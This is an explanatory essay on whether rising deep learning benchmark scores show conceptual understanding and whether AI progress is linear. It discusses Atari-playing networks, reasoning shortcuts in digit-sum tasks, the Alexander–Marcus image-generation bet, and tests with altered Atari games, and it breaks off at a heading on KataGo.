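# Does benchmark progress in deep learning show conceptual understanding, and is AI progress linear?

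## The two questions and the terms they need

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a task from data or from trial and error, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote in advance. Researchers compare these programs mostly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Those scores have risen a great deal since the early 2010s. Scores alone don't establish that a system understands the subject of a test or that AI will keep improving at a particular rate, though some people infer the first from a high score and many infer the second from a run of rising scores. Researchers were arguing over both inferences well before the present generation of chatbots.

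Sarah Constantin raised doubts about both in 2017 on her blog, srconstantin. Her post of 28 January includes a video of a program playing the Atari game Breakout. The player slides a bar along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks at the top, earning points when the ball hits bricks and losing a life when it gets past the bar. The program had found what Constantin called the optimal strategy, tunneling through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. But its bar moved in erratic jerks. A player who knew the law of reflection, that a ball leaves a surface at the angle at which it arrived, would predict where the ball would land and move the bar near that spot. The program didn't do this, and Constantin judged its learning "creative" but not "conceptual". She saw the same in a video of Pong, where a learning program played much better than a hand-coded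 one but twitched more.

The method behind such players came from DeepMind, an AI company in London. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a player built around a neural network, which is a stack of layers of simple units loosely inspired by nerve cells. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before and passes on the result. Every connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the output improves. This player was trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network gets only a reward, here when the score goes up, and is never shown a correct move. Training makes the choices that led to rewards more likely.

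The Breakout network takes the last four frames it received, reduced to small grey images, and outputs one number for each available move. That number, written Q(s, a), estimates the rewards still to come if the player makes move a in situation s. The program stores its moves and their results and trains on random samples from the store. If a move brought reward r and led to situation s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). This target is the reward just earned plus the estimated value of the best next move a′, with a factor γ that discounts later rewards. To play, the program picks the move with the highest number. No step refers to a ball, a bar or an angle. Mnih and colleagues call the method model-free because the program learns the value of moves without explicitly estimating how the game works. The method therefore does not require the network to discover the law of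 reflection, but the middle layers could still encode something like it.

On Breakout, the program averaged 168 points, compared with 31 for an expert human after about two hours of play and 1.2 for random moves. The maximum score is 864, according to *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026). The same design learned six other games with mixed results. On Seaquest, a submarine game, it averaged 1,705 points, while the human scored 28,010. Mnih and colleagues suspected that the program did badly on games that need a strategy over long time scales. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network that had learned one Atari game could not play another well.

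The jerky bar is weaker evidence than Constantin took it for. The reward depends only on bricks, so a bar that twitches but arrives in time earns as much as one that moves smoothly. Some of the jerkiness may also come from the test procedure rather than the network. When Mnih and colleagues tested their program, they made it take a random move 5% of the time, and in most games it chose a move only on every fourth frame and repeated it in between. Constantin does not give the settings for the run in her video. But the high score is no better as evidence that the network understands the game, since a network could earn it by learning which moves tend to score points in each familiar arrangement of pixels. The first question is therefore whether a good score shows that a system has grasped the concepts a person would use to get it, or only that it has found some way to reach the right answers.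 Changing the game and seeing whether the system still plays well is a much better test than watching the bar.

### The pace of progress

Most of the January post is about the rate of improvement. Constantin gathered results from chess, Go, arcade games, image and speech recognition, translation and language tasks, and asked how they had grown relative to compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. In strategy games, she found that exponential growth in hardware had produced only roughly linear growth in Elo rating, a scale on which a given difference between two players always means the same odds of winning. Speech recognition and several language tasks also seemed to her to be improving at a roughly steady rate.

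Suppose, for example, that compute doubles every year and each doubling adds 50 points to a program's rating. The rating then rises in a straight line, by 50 points a year, but after ten years the program uses about a thousand times as much compute. Such steady progress is very expensive, and it stops when the doubling stops unless somebody finds a better method.

The second question is whether AI progress is linear, with equal gains in equal times, or accelerating, with growing gains. The answer depends on the scale, because a series that is straight in Elo points can be exponential in raw scores. Benchmarks also reach saturation, which means the best systems score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. The curve then flattens even if the systems keep improving. For example, Constantin first wrote that image recognition was slowing down, then added a correction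 that the gains were bound to shrink because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

Newer data also give some reason to doubt Constantin's account. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tested four measures of capability against a single straight line fitted to results from 2023 onward, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. The acceleration seemed to come from a kind of system that did not exist when she wrote.

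### What has changed since the Atari programs

Those systems are reasoning models, which are a kind of language model. A language model is a neural network that trains on very large amounts of text, basically by learning to predict what comes next, and can then write, translate, summarise or produce computer code. A reasoning model has further training to produce intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example adapted from real responses to a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning answers "a sugar cube" and defends the answer line by line. The reasoning model tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues, and settles on coffee. Part of the further training is again reinforcement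 learning, this time with a reward for answers that a computer can check, such as a mathematical proof. The extra steps use compute when the model answers, so capability no longer depends only on the size of the training run.

The first question is harder to answer when a model writes out a chain of thought. The chain looks like reasoning, much as the tunnel through the bricks looked like strategy, but in each case we still need to show what produced it. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models score over 90% on a collection of undergraduate-level exams in subjects from chemistry to law, but can fail to count the objects in a picture. They also describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions.

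### How the questions are connected

Constantin ends her January post with an observation by Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy. He thought that progress up to then had mostly been in general approaches to building narrow systems, which would not necessarily bring general systems much closer. The DeepMind design fits this description well, since the same method worked for both Breakout and Pong, but each trained network could play only its own game.

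If networks lack concepts, and this is why their skills don't transfer to other tasks, then rising scores on Breakout are a reason to expect only better play at Breakout, and rising scores on a hundred benchmarks are a reason to expect only a hundred better specialists. General ability would have to come from an advance that none of the benchmarks measure, so no one could use their trends to predict when it will happen. If networks do form concepts, the trends matter much more, because a gain on one benchmark is then partly a gain on tasks that nobody has tested yet.

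The dependence is only partial, however. Given enough training data, a system without concepts might still do a large share of the work that people pay for, and Constantin never denied that narrow AI could matter enormously to the economy. A network might also have concepts and still improve slowly. Language models have blurred the line that Brundage drew, since a single network now takes both the law examination and the chemistry examination. One would expect this breadth from a system with general concepts, but also from a system whose training text covered both subjects, so breadth alone does not settle the first question.

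### Constantin's posts and the two camps

The January post did not explain why deep learning would fall short of general intelligence. Constantin addressed this on 21 February 2017. She argued that nobody knew how to make a machine learn concepts, as opposed to clusters of similar-looking data, and that bigger versions of existing systems would probably not learn concepts by accident. If human-level AI arrived within a hundred years or so, she expected it to come through "some conceptual breakthrough". On 10 October she distinguished effortless thought, like playing a familiar piece on the piano, from effortful thought, like working on a proof, and guessed that the networks of the day were generally doing the effortless kind.

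All these observations concern systems of 2017 or earlier. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared only in that year, and reasoning models were still years off. Constantin did not claim that machines could never think as people do, "only that they're not doing so now". Her forecast is hard to score because her February post gives examples of major and minor advances but no rule for telling them apart. She counted neural networks themselves (1957) as a major advance and convolutional networks (1998), the kind that DeepMind used for Atari, as a minor one. A defender could count the transformer, or the training of reasoning models, among the advances she said would be needed, while a critic could call them more of the same at a larger size.

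Among the doubters, Constantin claimed in 2017 that a scientific idea was missing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, doubts the reliability of deep learning systems. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, he repeats his long-standing view that even with more data they would have trouble with facts, reasoning, unusual cases and generalisation. He told Marketplace (2025), an American business programme, that the way to general intelligence is through "world models", systems meant to capture how the world works. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute doubts the tests, because a task that requires abstraction from a person may not require it from a machine. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzle benchmark, objects to the usual idea of intelligence. He defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so a high score after vast training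 on similar tasks shows skill and little else. Others expect scale to be enough, or nearly enough. Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", as summarised in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, is that general methods with a lot of computation usually beat attempts to rebuild human thinking by hand. An essay in Fortune (2025) counts Elon Musk and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, among the champions of scaling, and quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI mocking the "mediocre deep learning skeptic".

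Many people hold intermediate views. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%, according to Transformer. His view is a milder version of what Constantin believed, even though DeepMind is scaling as hard as any other company.

An exchange between Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the disagreement. Alexander pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that Marcus had published lists of mistakes made by OpenAI's early language models, and that later versions quickly stopped making most of them. Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, the lack of "cognitive models of the world", had gone away. Alexander's examples are good evidence that particular failures do not last, so anyone basing an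 argument on current failures should be cautious. But no number of corrected mistakes can show that the underlying problem is solved unless the two first agree on what a system with such a model would do differently.

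## What a concept is and why a right answer does not prove one

Marcus and Alexander argued about "cognitive models" without a shared account of what one is. Constantin did offer a definition, though of a concept, in *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, her February 2017 post on srconstantin. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human-level intelligence includes making and using general claims, such as "all men are mortal".
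2. General claims need predicate logic, whose statements are about objects.
3. Those objects have to stay the same when the raw data are described differently.
4. Nobody knows a general way to attach probabilities to such claims and revise them as data come in.
5. Neural networks are a restricted kind of probabilistic model, so nobody knows how to do it with them either.
6. Bigger networks of the same kind are therefore unlikely to get there on their own.

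### Logic and objects

The simplest formal logic, propositional calculus, joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". It can express "Socrates is mortal" and "Plato is mortal" as separate statements. Predicate calculus adds "for all" and "there exists", so it can also express "all men are mortal". Constantin took this point from the writer David Chapman, who argues in *Probability theory does not extend logic* that propositional calculus cannot talk about objects at all, and that probability theory extends only this weaker logic. After 999 mortal men, probability theory gives a high chance that the next man is mortal too, but that is a prediction about one more case, not a general law from which his mortality follows.

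The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* covers formal languages that have both quantifiers and probabilities, so logicians could at least write such claims down. "Nobody knows how" is therefore too strong if it means that nobody had combined the two. The gap Constantin found was in getting from raw data to the objects that the claims are about. She quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2014 that a program could infer objects from pixels alone if it had a probabilistic model of how objects make up a world and produce pixel values. The program would still have to learn that model or be given it.

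Concepts also probably don't depend on predicate logic as closely as the argument requires. Constantin cites the psychologist Jean Piaget for the view that people don't learn deductive reasoning until adolescence, yet a five-year-old plainly has the concept of a dog.

The most important part of Constantin's definition is the requirement that objects survive a change of description. A grey image of 64×64 pixels is a list of 4,096 numbers. Suppose a program measures the distance between two images by comparing their lists number by number, and groups together all the images that are close to a stick figure. Constantin calls this cluster a percept. If somebody then upgrades the camera to 128×128 pixels, each new image is a list of 16,384 numbers. The program can't measure the distance between a new image and an old one, so it can't determine which new images belong to the cluster. "Man" is a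 concept in her sense because it picks out the same people in both sets of images.

For this upgrade the repair is easy, since an engineer can shrink each new image by averaging blocks of four pixels. That works only because the engineer knows how the two formats relate. No such formula turns a photograph of a man into a cartoon of one, or into the word "man".

Constantin (2015), in *What's a good ontology?*, discussed the view that concepts are simply clusters, and that a good cluster is one whose members differ little from each other compared with how much they differ from everything else. She noted that the clusters depend on how one measures similarity, and that this choice is subjective until people agree on a goal, such as labelling a shared set of images correctly. By 2017 she thought she had only been describing "high-level percepts" rather than concepts. Her point about similarity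 is still a useful warning about benchmarks. A model can do well on a shared set of images by using whatever similarities help to label them, and those similarities may be of no use for anything else.

Data do not fix the boundaries of human concepts either. The University of Leeds' *Kind concepts as idealised models* gives the example of dogs. People think of a dog's life as starting with a fertilised egg, but they could have started it one stage earlier, with the sperm and egg, without getting any fact wrong. So it would be unfair to demand that a network find the one true category in its data.

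The definition of a percept is also so broad that almost anything a network learns could count as one. A percept is a cluster of things that are similar by some measure, and the distances inside a trained network are such a measure. It is still useful to test whether a system picks out the same things when they are described in a different way.

### From "nobody knows how" to "training will not find it"

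Constantin compares ordinary networks, in which each weight is a single number, with probabilistic models, in which each weight has a probability distribution. Training a probabilistic model means starting with a guess about the weights and revising it as data arrive, as in Bayesian statistics. Ordinary training simplifies this by settling on one best-fitting set of weights. Constantin concludes that if nobody can solve a problem with the full Bayesian version, nobody can solve it with the simplified version.

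This doesn't follow, because a restricted problem can be easier than the general one. No general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every fifth-degree equation, but x⁵ = 32 is easy to solve. Constantin partly concedes this. A commenter pointed out that one family of algorithms has no guarantee of working in general Bayesian networks but does work in neural networks without loops, and she allowed that general claims might be more tractable there as well. She also made an exception for neural networks' advantage in "efficiency and scale", which is the advantage her opponents were counting on.

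The last step is the weakest. Even if researchers do not know how to build something, training might still produce it, because training can find things that nobody put in. DeepMind's Breakout player, for example, learned to tunnel through the bricks without anyone programming it to. Constantin saw this gap and offered two reasons to think that concepts would be different.

One reason comes from image recognition, where she argued that networks' already strong results rested on human knowledge. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters all over an image and combine the results at larger and larger scales. This design suits natural images, which are mostly smooth, and borrows from the visual cortex. She suspected that researchers would likewise need to understand how concepts work to train a network to learn them. But the knowledge built into a convolutional network is about how neighbouring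 pixels relate, and the network has to learn from examples what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Image recognition therefore fits at least as well with the opposite view, that a network needs only a little general structure and can learn the rest from examples.

Her other reason comes from biology, where larger drug-screening programmes and more molecular data have not reliably led to more successful drugs. A large search produces many false leads. If a laboratory screens 10,000 useless compounds with a test that wrongly passes 5% of them, it gets about 500 apparent hits. Training a network is a different sort of search, though, because each step corrects some of the remaining error, and researchers can check the result on fresh data in minutes, whereas a drug needs a clinical trial. Evolution produced human brains without anybody understanding how concepts work, so that understanding can't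 be strictly necessary. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years, and Constantin was talking about the next hundred years.

So the argument gives some reason for doubt but does not show that scale will fail, and Constantin said only that success by accident seemed unlikely to her. The drug analogy does hold in one respect, because many different settings of a network's weights can fit the same data, and some fit for the wrong reasons.

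### Right sums from wrong digits

Research on "reasoning shortcuts" makes this precise. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, use a task in which a program sees pictures of two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. A neural network turns the pictures x into a reading c = (c₁, c₂), and a fixed rule adds the two numbers to get the label y. For each label there is a set of readings that produce it:

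S(y) = {c : c₁ + c₂ = y}

For y = 10 the set has nine members, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). Training raises the probability that the system gives to the correct label, which is the total probability of all the readings in the set:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c in S(y)

Training depends only on the total probability of the set, not on how that probability is spread within it. A network can therefore read every pair of digits that adds up to 10 as (8, 2) and get the same perfect score as a network that reads the digits correctly. The mistake appears only when someone asks a different question about the same pictures, such as what the first digit minus the second is.

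| Digits in the pictures | Network's reading | Sum it gives | First minus second, from its reading | Correct difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 and 9 | 8 and 2 | 10 | 6 | −8 |
| 5 and 5 | 8 and 2 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

A network could identify which pairs add up to 10 without reading the digits. There are only a hundred ordered pairs, so it could learn each pair of shapes as one pattern that goes with one sum. To do this it has to process both pictures together. If it read each picture separately and classified every 1 as an 8, it would get 1 + 1 wrong.

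A network that reads each digit separately can still misread them. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give a toy case with two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. A third example, 4 + 4 = 8, would expose the error.

They also prove more generally that if the rule that turns concepts into labels gives the same label for two different sets of concepts, as addition does, a network flexible enough to learn any mapping can always assign the wrong concepts to some inputs and still get every label right. The proof takes the inputs that have one of these sets of concepts and assigns them the other. Neither a correct rule nor more data of the same kind, even an infinite amount, prevents this.

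The systems in these studies are neuro-symbolic, which means that a neural network produces symbols and explicit logical rules work out the answer from them. A designer can write the word "pedestrian" into a rule without the network learning to detect pedestrians. In one of Marconato and colleagues' examples, a driving program has the rule that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The program can mix up the two and still stop every time it should. If somebody then installs the same network in an ambulance, with a rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency, it will mistake pedestrians for red lights and drive at them.

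The theorem leaves open whether a network will learn the intended concepts, and in practice it often doesn't. When Galván-López and colleagues tested an earlier method that learns from the sums alone, it identified only 27% of the digits correctly. Their own method, which also gets one labelled picture of each digit, reached 96%. On a task with small sudoku boards, the figures were 32% and 99%. The researchers could fix this failure easily because they could list the ten concepts in advance and supply an example of each, but no one has such a list for everything a language model talks about.

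A correct answer is still evidence, and each additional kind of question rules out some wrong readings. If the program had to give both the sum and the difference of the two digits, only one reading would get both right. A language model is in a somewhat similar position because it has to handle the word "ball" in stories, physics problems and shopping lists, and fewer wrong ideas of a ball would work in all of these than in Breakout alone. This is a reason to give more weight to success across very different uses of a concept than to a high score on many questions of one type.

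### What other doubters ask for

Marcus, another critic of deep learning, proposes a different test in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018). He thinks a mind needs relationships between variables, such as x = y + 2. The system gives y a value, say 5, which he calls binding, and then applies an operation to get 7. Somebody who has the rule can apply it to any number, whereas the networks Marcus had studied needed large samples to approximate such a rule. He also wants a system to build complex thoughts out of simpler parts. To pass his test in Breakout, a system would need a rule relating the angle at which the ball leaves a surface to the angle at which it arrived, for every angle. Responding well to each of many familiar situations would not be enough.

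Mitchell puts more weight on meaning and analogy. People use common sense to grasp a situation and can apply an idea from one situation to another, for example from Breakout to a ball bouncing off the cushion of a billiard table. Chollet's standard of efficient learning would mean getting good at an unfamiliar game with little practice. Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist, and his colleagues have argued for causal models, which let a system explain what it observes and work out what would happen if something changed. A player with a causal model of Breakout could say where the ball would go if someone removed half the wall.

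A system can meet one of these criteria and fail another. A pocket calculator binds values to variables and applies operations to them correctly, even for numbers it has never been given, but it can't learn, so it would do well on Marcus's test in arithmetic and fail Chollet's. A dog can learn from a few throws where a ball will land without anything like an equation. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it understands, because they are using different tests.

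Marcus proposes a hybrid as a remedy, with deep learning for perception and symbols for abstract reasoning. The digit and driving examples show that a hybrid's variables and exact rules may still be about the wrong things. Symbols can let a system reason reliably from its concepts, but something else has to ensure that the concepts are the right ones.

### The reply of April 2017

Two months after Constantin's post, a reader replied that she had given no real evidence for the claim that networks do not learn concepts. The reader asked what the world would look like if networks did learn concepts, and thought it already looked that way.

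One of the examples was a network that generates pictures of faces from lists of numbers. Its makers averaged the lists for faces with glasses, then averaged the lists for faces without glasses. They could use the difference between the two averages to add glasses to another face and leave the rest of it much the same. Another network was trained only on flat images of faces, with no explicit information about three dimensions, yet one of the numbers it used controlled the rotation of the head. OpenAI had also just reported on a network that it had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single unit in this network tracked whether the review was favourable.

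These examples seriously weaken the inference from "nobody knows how" to "training will not find it". The researchers had not worked out how to represent sentiment, but the network learned to represent it because that helped it predict text. The examples do less to undermine the distinction between concepts and percepts, because no one had shown that the glasses direction would still mean glasses in a network that worked with drawings or with images of another size. Another participant in the discussion thought that such concepts suited the task a network had trained on and carried over to other tasks mostly by luck. Later research has found many more internal features of this kind and tested them more rigorously.

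The reader also demanded that every sceptic name in advance a task that would count as showing concepts. Otherwise, sceptics can decide after each new success that the task never needed concepts.

### A test named in advance

Something like this happened five years later with image generators. DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, could draw all the things in a description but often put them together wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. The general ability to make or understand a whole from its parts and their arrangement is called compositionality. Alexander expected somewhat better models to fix the problem within months. One of his readers, Vitor, thought the problem was fundamental, because following such a description needs "an actual internal world model".

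Alexander was confident because newer language models had stopped making some of the mistakes that older ones made. In *My Bet*, he reported that a newer version of GPT-3 got five to seven out of nine prompts right, depending on how strictly one marked, on prompts that Marcus had shown GPT-2 getting wrong. He also tried similar prompts, in case OpenAI had fixed Marcus's examples by hand. He admitted that these results did not prove Marcus wrong.

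In June 2022 he and Vitor bet $100 on five prompts:

- a stained glass picture in which a raven with a key in its mouth sits on the shoulder of a woman in a library
- an oil painting in which a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

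On 1 June 2025, the best image generator would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten was correct in every detail.

In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory because Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Imagen would not draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, showed the pictures to ten of its workers. Nine accepted the best cat picture, but the ten split evenly over whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and nobody thought the robot looked like a farmer. When other workers tried to guess the prompts from the pictures, none of them mentioned a farmer or a cathedral. Alexander withdrew his claim. The episode illustrates how easily someone who knows what a picture should contain will find it there.

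When Surge AI tried again with DALL-E 3 in January 2024, only the cat and farmer prompts passed. Chen, who reported this test in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, still expected Alexander to win by 2025 but wondered how well the bet measured understanding, because the prompts were not very detailed. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave a later Google model, Imagen 3, four out of five, while Alexander scored pictures from that model at three. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five right at the first attempt. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander recounts that the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, declared him the winner.

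Alexander concluded from this that there is no sharp line between matching patterns and understanding. In his view, systems move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and people call it understanding once the patterns are as deep as those humans can match. But when he asked GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth, the picture was not quite right. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once.

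Marcus accepted the result of the bet but not Alexander's interpretation of it. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he argued that success on five prompts is not mastery of compositionality, and that the prompts or pictures like them could have got into the training data because the prompts had been public for three years. He asked GPT-4o for five characters in a row, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed all four times. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

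The objection about mastery is right. The one about training data may be right, but Marcus does not show that it is, and his own evidence partly counts against it. GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which was not among the prompts in the bet. His failed prompt is also much harder than the five in the bet, with more figures and with bodies that hardly ever appear in pictures, so difficulty rather than novelty may explain the failure. Some of the older failures have since gone away. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), ChatGPT correctly drew a violin with strings but no bridge. In November 2024 it had included a bridge all three times. Willison (2026) shows a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut who rides a pelican on a bicycle.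 One picture is weak evidence, but DALL-E 2 got this kind of arrangement wrong.

Alexander's forecast was clearly better than Vitor's, but the bet was a flawed test of understanding, and better judging would not have corrected the flaw. Vitor had said that the task needed an internal world model, so GPT-4o's success could mean either that it had one or that Vitor was wrong about what the task needed. The pictures can't show which explanation is right. Fixing the exact prompts in advance stopped both sides from changing the terms, but it also gave developers three years to train on them. A better bet would fix the kind of prompt and the method of judging in advance, and have someone neutral write the actual prompts on the final day.

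### Evidence beyond the score

A tester can look for other evidence in the digit network by changing the conditions, for example by asking for the difference instead of the sum, or by using pairs of digits that never occurred together in training. A network that has only memorised sums will probably fail, but one that passes may just have been trained on similar changes.

A researcher can also look inside the network for activity that appears whenever the picture contains a 7, whatever digit is next to it. The rest of the network may not use this activity, so the researcher also has to alter it and see whether the answer changes to match.

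A system that works in steps can write down the two digits before it adds them, so that anyone can see whether it misread one. This helps only if the sum depends on what the system wrote. It might write "1 and 9" and still get 10 from a memorised pair of shapes.

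## Games with changed rules, screens and opponents

In a game, a researcher can easily change one thing and leave everything else alone. The researcher trains a program on the ordinary game, stops the training, makes a change that a player who understood the game would handle, and measures how far the score falls. In a game where a bar sends a ball back, someone who knows what the bar does can still play if it sits a little higher or turns red. A program that relies on the wrong part of the screen may fail completely, which lowers its score, whereas moving the bar jerkily may not.

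### Breakout with a moved bar

In 2017, the year of Constantin's posts, Kansky, Silver and colleagues ran this test on Breakout in *Schema Networks*. One version moved the paddle up by a few pixels, and another put a wall in the middle of the screen. A third had a group of bricks that reappeared somewhere else whenever the ball hit it. The last had no bricks, and the player had to keep three balls in play.

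They compared their own program, the Schema Network, with A3C, which succeeded the original DeepMind method and learns from many copies of the game at once. The Schema Network receives a list of labelled objects and learns small rules of cause and effect, such as that a ball touching a wall will move away from it in the next frame. Each rule is a template that applies to any object with the right properties, anywhere on the screen, which is close to the binding of variables that Marcus asks for. To choose a move, the program picks a reward it could reach soon and works backwards to the actions that would produce it.

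Neither program had any practice on the altered versions. Their average scores were:

| Version | A3C, screen only | A3C, screen and object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar moved up | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Moving target | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network averaged 36.3 on ordinary Breakout, so moving the bar or adding the wall barely lowered its score. Its score with three balls was nearly perfect, since a player in that version loses points only by dropping a ball.

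The result for A3C is harder to interpret because Kansky and colleagues do not give its score on ordinary Breakout. It had trained on only 200,000 frames, and later Atari experiments often use a thousand times as many, so it may have been a poor player even under the original rules. A further experiment partly addresses this problem, because both programs trained until they stopped improving. They trained on random mixtures of bricks, in which six colours earned a point and two lost one. The researchers then put all the good bricks on one side and the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good side and averaged 5.8 points. A3C showed no preference and averaged −3.8, or 1.6 with object labels, though all these scores varied a lot from game to game.

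The Schema Network also had a large advantage because its makers supplied the objects and decided that rules should apply everywhere on the screen. Its success shows that knowledge of how Breakout works is enough to pass the test, but not that a network could discover objects or general rules from pixels. A3C did badly even with the object labels, so the labels alone can't account for the difference.

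### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

The computer-controlled opponent in Pong moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle is usually at about the same height as the ball, and a player can use either one to decide where to go. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), Delfosse and colleagues found in 2024 that trained programs relied on the opponent's paddle. Maps of the parts of the screen that most influenced the programs had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so anyone looking at the maps would have thought the programs were following the ball.

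Blüml and colleagues then made the opponent stand still whenever the ball was moving towards the program. This should make the game easier, because the opponent has less time to get into position. Pong scores run from −21, if the program loses every point, to 21. The DeepMind method, DQN, fell from 19 to −15. Four of the five other deep learning methods also went from winning to losing. Only IMPALA, which uses a more complex network, kept winning, by 6 points instead of 9.

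The programs had found a shortcut, much like the misread digits that still gave correct sums. Following the opponent's paddle earned nearly the same reward in training as following the ball, so training did little to favor one over the other. A program can follow a paddle without working out where the ball will go. The result with the frozen opponent is therefore much better evidence than Constantin's jerky video that a program does not know the law of reflection, at least for these later programs.

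### Atari games made easier

The Pong experiment uses one of more than 220 altered versions of Atari games in the HackAtari collection. The games' source code is not public, so Blüml and colleagues overwrite values in the console's memory while the game runs. Most of their changes make a game easier or only change how it looks. This matters because a program could understand the original game and still fail at a harder one.

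They measure the change in a program's score with this formula:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M is the program's score on the original game, and M′ is its score on the altered one. R and R′ are the scores of random moves on those two versions. A result of 0 means nothing changed, and −100% means the program now plays no better than random. If random moves lose every point in both versions of Pong, DQN's change is (6 − 40) / 40, or −85%.

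The programs had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, which is over 900 hours at the console's 60 frames a second. The table shows how DQN, IMPALA and PPO, a widely used method, scored before and after some of the changes. Each figure is the average of the middle half of the results.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
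| Breakout, bar and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing, player red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

The two Breakout rows are the most informative. Recolouring the bricks made little difference, but recolouring the bar and ball ruined the performance of DQN and PPO. Both methods convert the screen to greyscale, so only the shade of the bar and ball changed in their input. Whatever these networks used to find the ball or the bar therefore fails Constantin's requirement that a concept survive a change of description.

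Other rows need more care to interpret. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, DQN could not get the chicken across when the traffic had stopped. PPO also did badly in that version, but it scored 39 in another that stops the cars at the edge, better than its 31 in the original. PPO's failure therefore depends on where the cars stand, so one altered version is not enough to judge what a program knows about roads.

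In Kangaroo, punching monkeys earns points, so even a perfect player might score less when the monkeys are removed. Fruit and rescuing the baby kangaroo still earn points, however, and PPO scored zero. Blüml and colleagues think the programs had learned to prioritize fighting enemies over rescuing the baby. If so, the programs had learned what the scoring rewarded rather than what a person would consider the aim of the game.

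To check that the changes were easy, the researchers recruited about 130 people online and gave each one game. People practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the altered version for 15. Their scores rose on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze changed. IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep learning methods did worse.

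Part of the human improvement probably comes from practice. The human players all played the altered version last and could keep learning as they played, whereas the programs' weights stayed fixed. People's scores rose even in Breakout with a red bar and ball, and a change of colour can hardly have made that game easier. Human practice doesn't explain the programs' collapse, because the researchers compared each program with its own earlier score, but the gap between people and programs would probably be smaller if the people had also been unable to learn during the altered version.

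Blüml and colleagues also tested programs that receive objects instead of a full screen. Changes of colour hardly affected these programs, but most changes to how a game works still affected them. The Schema Network did better, probably because it had learned what happens when objects meet and could plan again for each new layout. The object-based Atari programs had learned which move to make in a given situation, which is of little use when the game changes and the same situation calls for a different move. Recognising the right objects therefore seems to be only part of understanding a game.

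### A weak player that beats KataGo

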